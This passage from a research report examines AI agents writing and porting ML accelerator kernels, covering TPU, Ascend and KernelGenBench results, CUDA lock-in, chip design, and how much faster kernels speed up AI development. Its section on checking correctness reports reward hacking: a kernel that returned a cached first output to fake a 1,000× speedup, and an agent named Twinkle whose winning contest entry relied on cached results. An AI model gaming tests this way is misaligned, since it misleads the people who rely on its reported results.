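A hundred attempts without feedback solved a fifth of the tasks, while a single agent with five rounds of testing solved nearly all of them. The speedups count any kernel slower than XLA as 1×. This is reasonable if the user can keep the compiler's version, but it hides how slow those kernels were. The tests for some tasks also allowed errors of up to 10%.

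XLA is a strong baseline on the matrix-heavy tasks, where it already keeps the TPU's matrix units 60 to 95% busy. Tschand and colleagues found that even expert-written Pallas kernels were no faster than XLA on plain matrix multiplication. But on one kind of attention, where requests have different lengths and their data is scattered through memory, the expert kernel was 16.3 times as fast. An immature platform can therefore have excellent code for common operations but poor code for newer ones.

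Eight of the tasks have such expert kernels. An earlier search system called Autocomp, using Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a 1.60× speedup on them, compared with 2.08× for the expert kernels. In its own test, MaxKernel averaged 2.32×, compared with 2.02× for the human versions. Wang and colleagues kept hand-tuned kernels out of the documents their agents could search, although Gemini may have been trained on public ones.

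Amazon and Meta have similar systems for their own chips. *AccelOpt* (2026), a system for Amazon's Trainium, raised a set of kernels from 49% to 61% of peak throughput on the first generation of the chip, and from 45% to 59% on the second. These kernels had much more room to improve than a tuned NVIDIA kernel because they started at about half of peak. Meta mainly needed kernels that did not yet exist. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) reports that agents wrote kernels for 481 PyTorch operations on its MTIA chip, all of which passed PyTorch's tests. That project prioritised coverage over speed, while Meta's later KernelEvolve system also searches for faster versions.

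### Huawei Ascend

Ascend is the best-studied case of a chip that models barely know. Zheng and colleagues' system, EvoKernel, is known for raising the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% with GPT-5.2. Both figures are accurate, but the 11% comes from separate attempts that received no feedback. Other methods with the same model and the same limit of 30 attempts per task did better:

| Method | Single operations | Fused operations | Overall |
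|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| Repair using test results | 41% | 3% | 22% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 70% | 22% | 46% |
| EvoKernel | 90% | 76% | 83% |

Compared with an ordinary coding agent, then, EvoKernel raised correctness from 46% to 83%. Most of that gain came on fused operations.

EvoKernel keeps a memory of documentation, earlier kernels, and notes on what worked and failed. For each task, it finds related items and prefers those that have helped before. It gives each item a value, which it updates after every attempt that used the item:

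new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Until the system finds a correct kernel, the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. α sets how quickly an item's value changes. For example, if α is 0.5 and an item starts at 0, one success raises its value to 0.5, and a failure then lowers it to −0.25. Once a kernel works, the system rewards items that help make it faster.

The memory is useful beyond the task that produced it. After 17 rounds, EvoKernel had solved 64% of the fused operations when it started with a memory from the single operations, compared with 34% when it started with no earlier experience. Zheng and colleagues also gave a memory built with GPT-5.2 to weaker models and tested them on 50 tasks the memory didn't cover. DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct kernels rose from 6% to 58%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 4% to 32%. A team could therefore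 use a strong model to build knowledge of a chip and then switch to open-weight models, which could affect how well limits such as Anthropic's on kernels for non-standard chips work.

EvoKernel is much less successful at making Ascend kernels fast. Its best kernels were typically 3.6 times as fast as its first correct drafts, but many were still slower than Huawei's version of PyTorch. On a set of 70 attention operations, 55 of its Ascend kernels were correct, and only 12 of those beat the baseline. On NVIDIA, 68 were correct and 49 beat the baseline. The system did better on 15 operations from a recent DeepSeek design, for which vendors had had little time to write fast kernels. Ten of its kernels were correct, and six of those beat PyTorch, including one that was 42 times as fast.

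Later Chinese work has concentrated on giving agents better knowledge of the chip. *AgenticCANN* (2026) organises expert advice in six levels, from a description of the hardware to finished example kernels, and gives the agent different levels at different stages of the search. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CANNBot-CAKE* that this advice raised AgenticCANN's success rate from 57% to 86% on operations that treat each number separately. On fused operations, its success rate was 56%.

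*Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own experience isn't enough, because the agent rarely tries a technique it has never seen. Their system, AscendEvolve, searches 236 manuals, software headers and code libraries to answer each specific question. It also checks that the answer applies to the installed software version, since almost identical code from another version may not compile.

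With GPT-5.5, AscendEvolve's kernels gave correct results in 69% of test cases on the 53 operations in *CANN Bench*. Reflexion, a simpler agent that learns from its own failures, did equally well overall. But on the eight hardest operations, such as sparse attention, AscendEvolve got 35% of cases right and Reflexion got 4%.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test without the documents on the 21 operations one level below, and AscendEvolve's share of correct cases fell from 60% to 40%. This drop shows how much AscendEvolve depends on the documents. But Reflexion, a simpler agent, reached 61% on the same operations, so a simpler agent can make up for the missing documents at that level.

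Huawei reports the highest scores for its own system, CAKE. The system turns each operation into a package that an engineer can install and call from Python, and it draws on a shared library of lessons from earlier runs. On the Ascend 950PR, its kernels passed all 1,060 public test cases and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones, with an average speedup of 1.33× over the baseline.

The leaderboard selects CAKE's best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark, so these results show what Huawei could produce over repeated attempts, but not how often one run succeeds. Huawei also wrote the benchmark. A correct kernel that matches the baseline gets 75 points out of 100, and CAKE averaged 63 in the hidden tests of the eight hardest operations. CAKE passed almost 95% of those cases, so it must have lost most of the points on speed, and many of these kernels were probably slower than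 Huawei's existing ones.

A correct kernel can still be far from fast, as one of CAKE's longer searches shows. The search was for a kernel for an operation from a recent DeepSeek design, which had no official fast kernel. Over 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model, CAKE cut the total running time over 20 test cases from 1,452 µs to 776 µs. The final kernel still took 12.6 times as long, on average, as the theoretical hardware limit.

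A kernel can need repairs even when it moves to a closely related chip. In the same search, Pan and colleagues developed the kernel on an Ascend 910B2, which has 48 vector cores, but the official test used an Ascend 910C, which has 40. The first submission failed 12 of the 20 cases because two parts of the program used inconsistent memory layouts on the new chip. CAKE fixed the fault in the last round.

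### Other Chinese accelerators

KernelGenBench, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, gives the broadest comparison. Zang and colleagues tested agents on 110 PyTorch operations, using NVIDIA's A100, chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two platforms they agreed not to name. The agents wrote Triton on all six, with up to 30 minutes per task. The table compares Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with AutoKernel, a specialised kernel agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.0. Speeds are relative to PyTorch on the same chip and cover only the tasks the agent solved.

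| Platform | Claude Code, correct | Claude Code, speed | AutoKernel, correct | AutoKernel, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 92% | 0.86× | 87% | 1.00× |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80× | 56% | 1.01× |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87× | 64% | 0.99× |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83× | 25% | 1.01× |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18× | 53% | 0.82× |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89× | 59% | 1.00× |

Claude Code wrote correct kernels for most tasks on every platform. AutoKernel did almost as well on NVIDIA but much worse elsewhere, so a specialised agent's results on one chip may be a poor guide to its results on another. Correct kernels can also be slow. On Platform A, Claude Code solved 89% of the tasks, but its kernels were more than five times slower than the existing ones.

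Most results come from one run each, so gaps of a few percentage points may be chance. The increase in tokens and time on unfamiliar chips is clearer. Claude Code used 84 million tokens and nine hours on NVIDIA. On the other platforms it used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and 1.7 to 2 times as much time, mostly because it hit more compiler and runtime failures.

### Does automatic porting weaken CUDA lock-in?

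CUDA runs only on NVIDIA's chips, and companies have spent almost two decades building software around it. A company that switches to another accelerator may have to rewrite its kernels, replace NVIDIA's libraries and profilers, and retrain some of its engineers. This dependence, known as CUDA lock-in, can make an NVIDIA chip cheaper overall even when a competitor sells similar hardware for less. Chinese developers have an extra reason to switch, since US export controls restrict which NVIDIA chips they can buy.

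Automatic porting clearly reduces the work of getting code to run. Agents have produced correct kernels for all 50 JAXBench tasks on the TPU and for nearly all of Huawei's hidden test cases. A chip maker that lacks hundreds of ordinary operations no longer needs a specialist to write each one. Triton also helps because it works on several makers' chips, but the results from Iluvatar CoreX and Platform A show that a shared language doesn't guarantee code will compile or run well.

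The operations that are hardest to replace are also harder for agents. Besides the PyTorch operations, Zang and colleagues tested 50 from vLLM, the program for serving language models, choosing ones that companies must rewrite when they leave NVIDIA. For this test, they ran two coding agents, each with two models, on NVIDIA hardware, the easiest setting. All four combinations failed on 13 of the 50, compared with five of the 110 PyTorch operations. The 13 included kinds of attention, quantised matrix multiplication and mixture of experts, which take up much of a language model's running time.

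Speed is a larger obstacle. Suppose a competitor's chip costs 30% less than an NVIDIA chip and could do the same amount of work. If its kernels run at half the speed of NVIDIA's, the buyer needs two chips to replace each NVIDIA chip and pays 40% more. If better kernels raise that to 80%, the buyer needs 1.25 chips and pays 12.5% less. A search that speeds up slow kernels can therefore change which chip is worth buying, even if the kernels are still slower than NVIDIA's.

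The speedups on other chips compare a new kernel with older code on the same chip, so CAKE's 1.33× shows progress on Ascend but not how Ascend compares with an H100. A fair test would run a whole model on both systems and compare the cost per token, including electricity and the traffic between chips.

Porting also has to continue as models and chips change. NVIDIA benefits from the same tools, and models still write CUDA more reliably than any rival's language. So far, automatic porting has weakened the lock-in that came from missing code. The lock-in that comes from NVIDIA's faster and more mature software has shrunk but is still substantial on chips such as Ascend.

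### AI in chip design

To design an accelerator, engineers choose its main parts, describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, check that the description is correct, turn it into logic gates, and arrange the gates and wires on the chip. AI has contributed to several of these stages, and the best-known examples come from Google.

AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system, decides where to put large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the TPU v6e, the chip used in the MaxKernel tests, with 6.2% less wire than human experts' layouts. Shorter wires generally save power and make a chip easier to run at high speed. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had found that conventional software did better than their own reconstruction of the method. Google replied that the researchers had left out the training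 on earlier chips that the method depends on. Outsiders can't repeat Google's comparison on its private designs, so AlphaChip's advantage over the best conventional tools remains uncertain.

The clearest example for circuit descriptions is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system. In 2025 it found unnecessary bits in a circuit that the TPU uses for matrix multiplication and rewrote the Verilog without them. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve made a small improvement to an existing circuit, which is a much smaller task than designing a whole accelerator.

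Verification, the work of checking a design before manufacture, takes up much of a chip project. Language models can write tests and help find the cause of a failure. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published the benchmark *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*. The best models solved at most 34% of its code-writing tasks on the first attempt. Tasks that involved verification were especially hard. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

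Chip design is a poor fit for hill climbing because each trial takes too long. A kernel search might test 900 candidates at one minute each, which takes 15 hours on one chip. If each candidate were a circuit layout that needed six hours of processing, the same search would take 225 days on one machine. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total amount of computing. A test on real silicon takes months, and for an advanced chip it can cost millions of dollars.

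Designers therefore use faster estimates, such as total wire length or a simulation of part of the chip. A search can improve the estimate without improving the finished chip, much as a kernel can pass a weak test without working properly. For example, a layout with less total wire may have one long connection that slows the whole chip. Mistakes are also harder to fix. An engineer can replace a faulty kernel in minutes, but a fault in a finished chip may require another round of manufacturing.

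Small circuits are an exception, because software can often prove that a rewritten circuit gives the same outputs as the original for every possible input, and estimate its size and speed without making it. A search can then test many versions quickly, with a stronger guarantee of correctness than most kernel tests provide. Designers have no such check when they choose how much memory or how many matrix units to include, because the best choice depends on which models people will run when the chip goes on sale years later.

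## Who can now do work that needed a specialist?

Programmers who have never worked as kernel engineers can now produce fast kernels with a coding model, as long as someone has defined the task and built a reliable test. Models write nearly all of the code and do much of the measurement. People still usually decide what to optimise and check that a fast kernel does what it is supposed to do.

### The parts of the job

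| Part | What models supply | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the bottleneck | Ideas for speeding up a given kernel | Which kernel to work on, and when to change approach |
| Knowing the hardware | Most of it for NVIDIA chips | Guides to newer or rarer chips |
| Writing the code | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Reading profiles | Running the profiler and proposing fixes | Rules about which readings matter |
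| Checking correctness | Running the tests | Designing the tests and investigating suspicious results |
| Integrating the kernel | Most of the code changes | Review and approval |

The best evidence on code writing comes from the MLSys 2026 kernel contest, which the University of Washington team entered with kernels that no human had edited. A team at Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen, worked on the same tasks in a similar way. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three CUDA kernels that nobody on the team reviewed or edited. In the official evaluation, their mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, an expert-written library. The top entry in the track that allowed human guidance reached 1.68×.

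The Intellifusion team had to redirect the search. The agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, and looked for too few outside references. They also sometimes dropped a good change because an unrelated bug had made the kernel fail. Bhakta's July 2026 talk, *Autoresearch for Kernels*, similarly described agents as good at picking block sizes but poor at high-level ideas, such as deciding to pipeline a computation.

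Hardware knowledge is easier to pass on because an expert can write it down once. *Custom CUDA Kernels with Codex CLI* (2026) describes a guide that covers the essentials of kernel writing for agents in about 550 tokens, roughly a page. The guide comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Luo and colleagues gave their agents a reference manual for the B200 and notes on using the profiler.

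Agents can also use profiler data well, with some help. When the PyTorch team added hardware measurements to KernelAgent, its kernels ran 2.02 times as fast as those from the earlier version and reached 89% of the H100's roofline. In Gai and colleagues' experiment, raw profiler readings made the results worse, but combining the readings with engineers' rules of thumb improved them.

Checking correctness takes the most human judgement. In Luo and colleagues' early runs, the mixture-of-experts kernel sometimes showed a speedup of more than 1,000×. The test reused the same input memory in every run, so the kernel could save its first output and return it each time. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a similar case. Its author, an AI agent called Twinkle, had a contest entry that took first place with a time of 1.2 ms, against 7.1 ms for second place. Twinkle's owner asked how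 that was possible. The entry had relied on cached results, and it came off the leaderboard.

Auditing benchmark results for reward hacking takes a lot of time. In a funding request on Manifund, Elliot Arledge asks for $15,000 to run a kernel benchmark for six months, including $5,000 for his own time, most of which goes into this auditing.

### How much human direction helps

A team at Baidu compared kernels from agents working under human direction with kernels from an autonomous search. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, report these speedups over FlashInfer on a B200:

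| Kernel | With human direction | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 18.05× | 3.81× |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated DeltaNet, writing a token | 1.12× | 0.83× |

In the directed runs, agents wrote candidate kernels in CUDA, Triton and CuTe. People designed the tests, wrote guides, collected reference kernels and decided which candidates to accept. When progress stopped, they switched to another model family or programming language.

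The autonomous runs used a different search program, LoongFlow, so we can't attribute the whole gap to human direction. Kamahori and colleagues at the University of Washington got the opposite result on Gated DeltaNet, where their autonomous agent beat the one they guided. But they had given the autonomous agent a profiler and a library of notes on GPU programming, so it had some expert help from the start.

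### Programmers without kernel experience

There seems to be no controlled study of whether AI lets non-specialists do a kernel engineer's work. Such a study would give programmers without GPU experience the same tasks with and without a coding agent, and compare their kernels with a specialist's. In the nearest study, *Tutoring LLM into a Better CUDA Optimizer* (2025), experts instead helped the AI, guiding OpenAI's o3-mini through three CUDA assignments as a teacher would guide a junior programmer.

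The most detailed first-hand account is sankalp's *Auto-research with codex*. The author had known the basics of kernel optimisation for a year but had never done it professionally. In June 2026, sankalp entered a contest run by GPU Mode, an online community for GPU programmers. The task was QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one.

sankalp finished 12th of 183, one place below a principal engineer at NVIDIA. Over 14 days and more than 1,500 submissions, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 cut the average running time from about 419 ms for PyTorch's standard routine to 1.8 ms, a speedup of 232×. The two AI subscriptions sankalp used cost $200 and $20 a month.

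Lack of expertise became a problem later in the contest. Codex reached 5 ms on the most important matrix size within a day. Below about 3 ms, it kept adjusting parameters and trying variants of the same idea, so sankalp had to learn more about the algorithm to suggest new directions. For a long time, the search also kept only the best kernel, so it discarded promising designs before tuning them.

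sankalp puts one missed improvement, keeping part of the matrix in 16-bit format throughout, down to a lack of domain knowledge. The entry also made little use of the B200's newest matrix-unit instructions. sankalp thinks that someone with no background could get a respectable speedup in such a contest, but probably wouldn't reach the top ten.

David Robertson, a Python and TypeScript programmer, had even less experience. *How to Beat Unsloth's CUDA Kernel Using Mojo* (Robertson, 2026) describes how he used ChatGPT and a documentation agent to solve a puzzle set by Unsloth, which makes software for training language models. The puzzle was to write a kernel that converts 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers on a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU.

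The first version took 25 seconds, compared with 5.33 seconds for the puzzle's baseline. The final version took 3.46 seconds. By then, Unsloth had improved its own kernel to 3.70 seconds, so the speedup over it on the T4 was only 1.07×. On three newer GPUs, the speedup was 1.25× to 1.84×.

These accounts show that a non-specialist can succeed, but not how often. People who fail rarely write about it, and Robertson's post appeared on the blog of Modular, which makes the programming language named in the post's title.

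Both programmers also started with a well-defined problem. Someone else had chosen the operation, written the reference code and set a target. GPU Mode's system tested each submission and returned a time for every matrix size. Neither programmer had to work out which kernel in a large model was worth improving, or get the new kernel working in a production system.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's own models have caught up with job applicants on a timed optimisation test. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, designed the test and described this change in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. More than 1,000 applicants have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

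Applicants speed up a program on a simulated chip that resembles a TPU. The program searches through a tree, so they need no background in machine learning. They start with code that does one thing at a time, then spread the work over the chip's parallel units and manage its small on-chip memory by hand. They may use AI.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where the model began to have difficulty and started a second version of the task from there. He added features to the simulated chip and shortened the limit to two hours.

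Claude Opus 4.5 passed that version in under an hour. It then stopped because it wrongly concluded that memory bandwidth made further gains impossible, a mistake most applicants also make. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found a way around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human result in that time, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

Anthropic considered banning AI from the test or requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone. Hume didn't want a ban, partly because people still use AI on the job. A higher bar would also have been difficult, because applicants spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem and would struggle to keep up with the model.

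Hume first tried replacing the test with a problem from real work, rearranging data in a TPU's registers without memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, probably because engineers on many platforms have met similar problems. The company now gives applicants unusual puzzles with a tiny instruction set. Applicants try to use as few instructions as possible and have to build their own debugging tools. Opus 4.5 did worse than people on these puzzles. Hume regrets that the new test is less like the job.

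Anthropic published the original problem as an open challenge, with these scores for comparison:

| Model and setting | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Opus 4.5, ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's harness | 1,579 |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

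The 1,790-cycle result roughly matches the best human performance in two hours. The best human solution with unlimited time was still much faster than all of these results, but Anthropic has since released several stronger models that may have closed the gap.

The test covers only part of the job, because it gives applicants one program and an exact score. According to Hume, the company's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design and performance analysis. They also work out how to verify that their systems are correct and how to simplify Claude's code.

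### Open-weight and closed models

Access to expertise also depends on whether a team needs a closed model. Zang and colleagues tested one closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, and three open-weight models on 210 operations using an NVIDIA A100. The table shows the share each model got right. The last four columns show results for the model working as an agent in Claude Code.

| Model | One attempt, no feedback | Agent, all tasks | PyTorch operations | vLLM operations | cuBLAS routines |
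|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 87% | 92% | 68% | 94% |
| GLM-5.0 | 21% | 67% | 72% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7% | 62% | 80% | 38% | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2% | 49% | 69% | 26% | 26% |

Opus led on every kind of task, but the harness made a bigger difference than the model. Qwen3.5-27B, small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU, solved 62% of the tasks as an agent, while Opus solved 41% in one attempt without feedback. Qwen's largest deficits were on vLLM's specialised operations and NVIDIA's cuBLAS routines. All four agents' correct kernels were slower than the existing ones, averaging 0.69× to 0.83× their speed.

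A longer search can narrow the gap. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3* lists results from *Kernel-Smith*'s 40-round search, averaged over KernelBench's three levels. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote correct kernels for 94.7% of the tasks, about the same as Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro (94.3%) and a little below Opus 4.6 (99.3%). Its mean speedup of 3.44× was slightly higher than Opus's 3.33×.

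Opus was much further ahead on whole networks, with a mean speedup of 2.02×. Wizwand lists 1.26× for Gemini and 1.14× for DeepSeek. DeepSeek beat PyTorch on 32% of these tasks, about half as many as Opus.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. In Kundu and colleagues' more recent matrix multiplication test, the open-weight Kimi K3 came within about 6% of Claude Opus 5. On Arledge's benchmark, a closed model, Claude Fable 5, was the first to fuse an entire task into a single kernel launch, and its kernel ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference.

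### What a small local model can do

Some teams can't send their code to an outside company, or can't afford a large model. In *Correct First, Fast Second*, Tsou and Wu (2026) tested what such a team could do with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight model from 2024, without further training. They ran 30 KernelBench tasks, ten from each level, on a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017.

| Method | Single operations | Fused operations | Whole networks | Overall |
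|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 30% |
| Prompt with a profile and advice | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 43% |
| Up to three rounds of repair | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 30% |
| Agent with four roles | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 30% |

Correct kernels averaged 0.97× to 0.99× PyTorch's speed, depending on the method. On the large matrix multiplications, the model matched PyTorch only when its program called PyTorch's own multiplication. It gained speed mainly by fusing small memory-bound steps, and the agent's best kernel reached 1.23×.

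The most successful prompt included advice from people who knew GPUs, which was to leave matrix multiplications and convolutions to NVIDIA's libraries, because those would be faster, and to fuse the less compute-intensive steps around them.

Tsou and Wu first told their agent to write custom kernels for every task, and it got only 3% right. They then told the model to aim for a correct kernel first, generated several candidates per round and used the test to choose among them. With one candidate per round, the revised agent still solved 3% of the tasks, but it solved 27% with two and 33% with eight. Error messages helped much less than extra candidates, because the model rarely repaired a failed kernel.

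Even running the tests took some skill. One generated kernel got stuck in an endless loop and blocked a GPU for 14 hours. Tsou and Wu then limited each candidate to 240 seconds.

KernelZero showed that training can make a model of this size much more capable. But unless someone else releases such a model, a team needs expertise, data and computing power to train its own.

### Wider access or more output from experts?

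One view is that models give kernel expertise to teams that never had it. Luo and colleagues conclude from their contest work that deep CUDA knowledge isn't always necessary, and that limited knowledge can be enough to choose a promising direction. Results from sankalp and Robertson support this for self-contained problems. Written guides and open-weight models make the same help available to many more people.

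The other view is that models mainly increase the output of teams that already have experts, chips and test harnesses. The evidence from production fits this view better. The companies known to use generated kernels, such as LinkedIn, Meta and Baseten, already employed engineers who could set up the work and judge the results. Neither sankalp nor Robertson reports putting a kernel into production.

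Experts also keep an advantage when everyone has access to the same agents, because they know which ideas to try next and can often afford longer searches. Luo and colleagues used about 1.9 billion tokens on their three kernels. That would cost about $9,500 at $5 per million tokens, the input price Brodsky and colleagues paid for a later Claude model, although cached input costs less and output costs more.

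Which view is right in a given case probably depends on the test harness. A generalist with a good harness can get a fast kernel for a common operation without understanding every line. Without one, they may not notice that a kernel is wrong, or that it speeds up something that hardly matters. Experts can help generalists by publishing their harnesses, because running a good test takes much less skill than designing one.

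## How much do faster kernels speed up frontier AI development?

A faster kernel shortens a training run only in proportion to the time the run spends in that kernel, so a single improvement to a well-tuned system usually saves a few percent or less. Gains can be several times larger in untuned systems. Faster kernels also make models cheaper to run and new ideas quicker to test.

### Amdahl's law

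The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a kernel takes share p of a program's running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The term 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the kernel's time. For example, if a kernel takes 20% of the time and becomes twice as fast, the program needs 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its old time, so it runs 1.11 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the program would run only 1.25 times as fast.

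Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the best-known real case, in which the company's search system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This sped up an important kernel in the Gemini models by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Those two figures give a rough estimate of p, the kernel's original share of training time. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, it needed 1/1.23 = 0.813 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. Total training time fell by 1%, so p × 0.187 = 0.01, and p is about 5%. If the 23% means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, p is 4.3%. The 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

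Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have made training only about 1.05 times as fast, because the kernel took 5% of training time. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes a much larger share, so this kernel presumably handles only some of Gemini's multiplications.

The same formula can estimate the effect of other improvements. The last three rows below combine assumed speedups with the shares that Agarwal and colleagues measured when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model. For small operations, we use the top of their measured range.

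| Improvement | Share of training time | Speedup of that part | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 5% | 1.23× | 1.01× |
| Faster matrix multiplication and attention | 64% | 1.1× | 1.06× |
| Faster normalisation, activations and similar steps | 17% | 2× | 1.09× |
| The same small steps in no time at all | 17% | Unlimited | 1.20× |

Optimising the small steps, which models already do well, can therefore save only a little time overall, while optimising matrix multiplication and attention can save much more. These measurements leave out traffic between machines, which would make all of these gains smaller in a large training run.

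A 1% saving is still valuable at Google's scale, because it frees every chip for a day in a 100-day training run. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for the effect on a whole model. If attention took 10% of a model's running time, a 32.5% speedup would make the model about 2.5% faster.

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Training an ordinary transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This gives

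utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak rate per chip)

Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens a second. They perform 420 quadrillion useful operations a second out of a combined peak of 989 quadrillion, so utilisation is 42%.

Real figures for large runs have been similar. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, using 8,000 to 16,000 H100s. Leading companies have published few such figures since, so the best systems may now do better. The rest of the capacity is lost to waiting for other chips, memory-bound steps and similar delays, and better kernels can recover only part of it.

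How much a developer can gain depends on where it starts. Two invented examples show the difference:

- A mature system goes from 40% to 45% utilisation. The same chips do 45/40 = 1.125 times as much work.
- An immature system goes from 10% to 40%. The same chips do four times as much work.

The second case is more likely with a new chip or an unusual model design, for which few good kernels exist. Companies outside the leading AI labs may also have more room to improve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's uses, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both training and use of its models of atomic forces by about four times. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so the search must have changed more than the kernels, because a new kernel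 for the same computation only makes a model faster.

Training can get faster without utilisation rising. A model design that needs half the arithmetic can train twice as fast at the same utilisation. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raises the chip's peak rate, so a run can become faster while its utilisation falls.

### Inference, reinforcement learning and new architectures

AI companies use many of their chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers and staff. Faster inference kernels can free some of those chips for research. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for inference and 40% for research. If inference becomes 1.1 times as fast, the same service needs only 54.5% of the chips. The other 5.5% can go to research, giving it 14% more chips than before. However, cheaper inference may attract more use, which would take up some of the freed chips.

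Faster inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. If generation takes 70% of the time and becomes 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives 1.19 times as much reinforcement learning per chip. The gain is smaller if chips have to wait for slow tests or for the longest attempts to finish.

The effect on new architectures is harder to measure. A promising design can look bad because its first implementation is slow, as in the Stanford example of a researcher with a new attention method. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, and Meta's *KernelEvolve* brought similar time savings.

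Amdahl's law applies to researchers' time too. If a project takes eight weeks, including three for writing kernels, and an agent cuts those three weeks to half a week, the project finishes 1.45 times as fast. Many projects use standard kernels and would gain nothing. But some researchers may now test designs they would otherwise have abandoned, and a count of hours saved would not include that benefit.

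### A 70-fold speedup on a small task

One of Anthropic's tests measures how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time a model achieves with all correctness tests passing. Like the company's kernel task, the test gives the model self-contained code and a clear score.

Earlier versions of the test ran on whichever processor happened to be available, which affected the results. Anthropic repeated it in June 2026 on a fixed type of processor, with about 30 trials per model:

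| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× |

Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, mainly because it usually stopped after one round of further optimisation. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

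The same system card says that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of Anthropic's progress. These results are compatible because a frontier training run starts with code that experts have already tuned, and at 40% utilisation a 70-fold gain is impossible. Programming is also only part of research. If it took 40% of the working time and became 70 times as fast, the whole process would be 1.65 times as fast.

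That calculation assumes that the other work stays the same, but researchers may change how they work when code becomes cheap. Kwa, a researcher at METR, compared several assumptions in July 2026. In the strictest case, programming can't replace any other work. If that other work takes half of the time, even free code can at most double the output. A common economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, is more generous:

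output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If a is 0.5 and the amount of code grows eightfold, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, because more code partly makes up for the lack of other work. Kwa concluded that Anthropic's gain was plausibly above 2×, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

### Anthropic's measurements in autumn 2026

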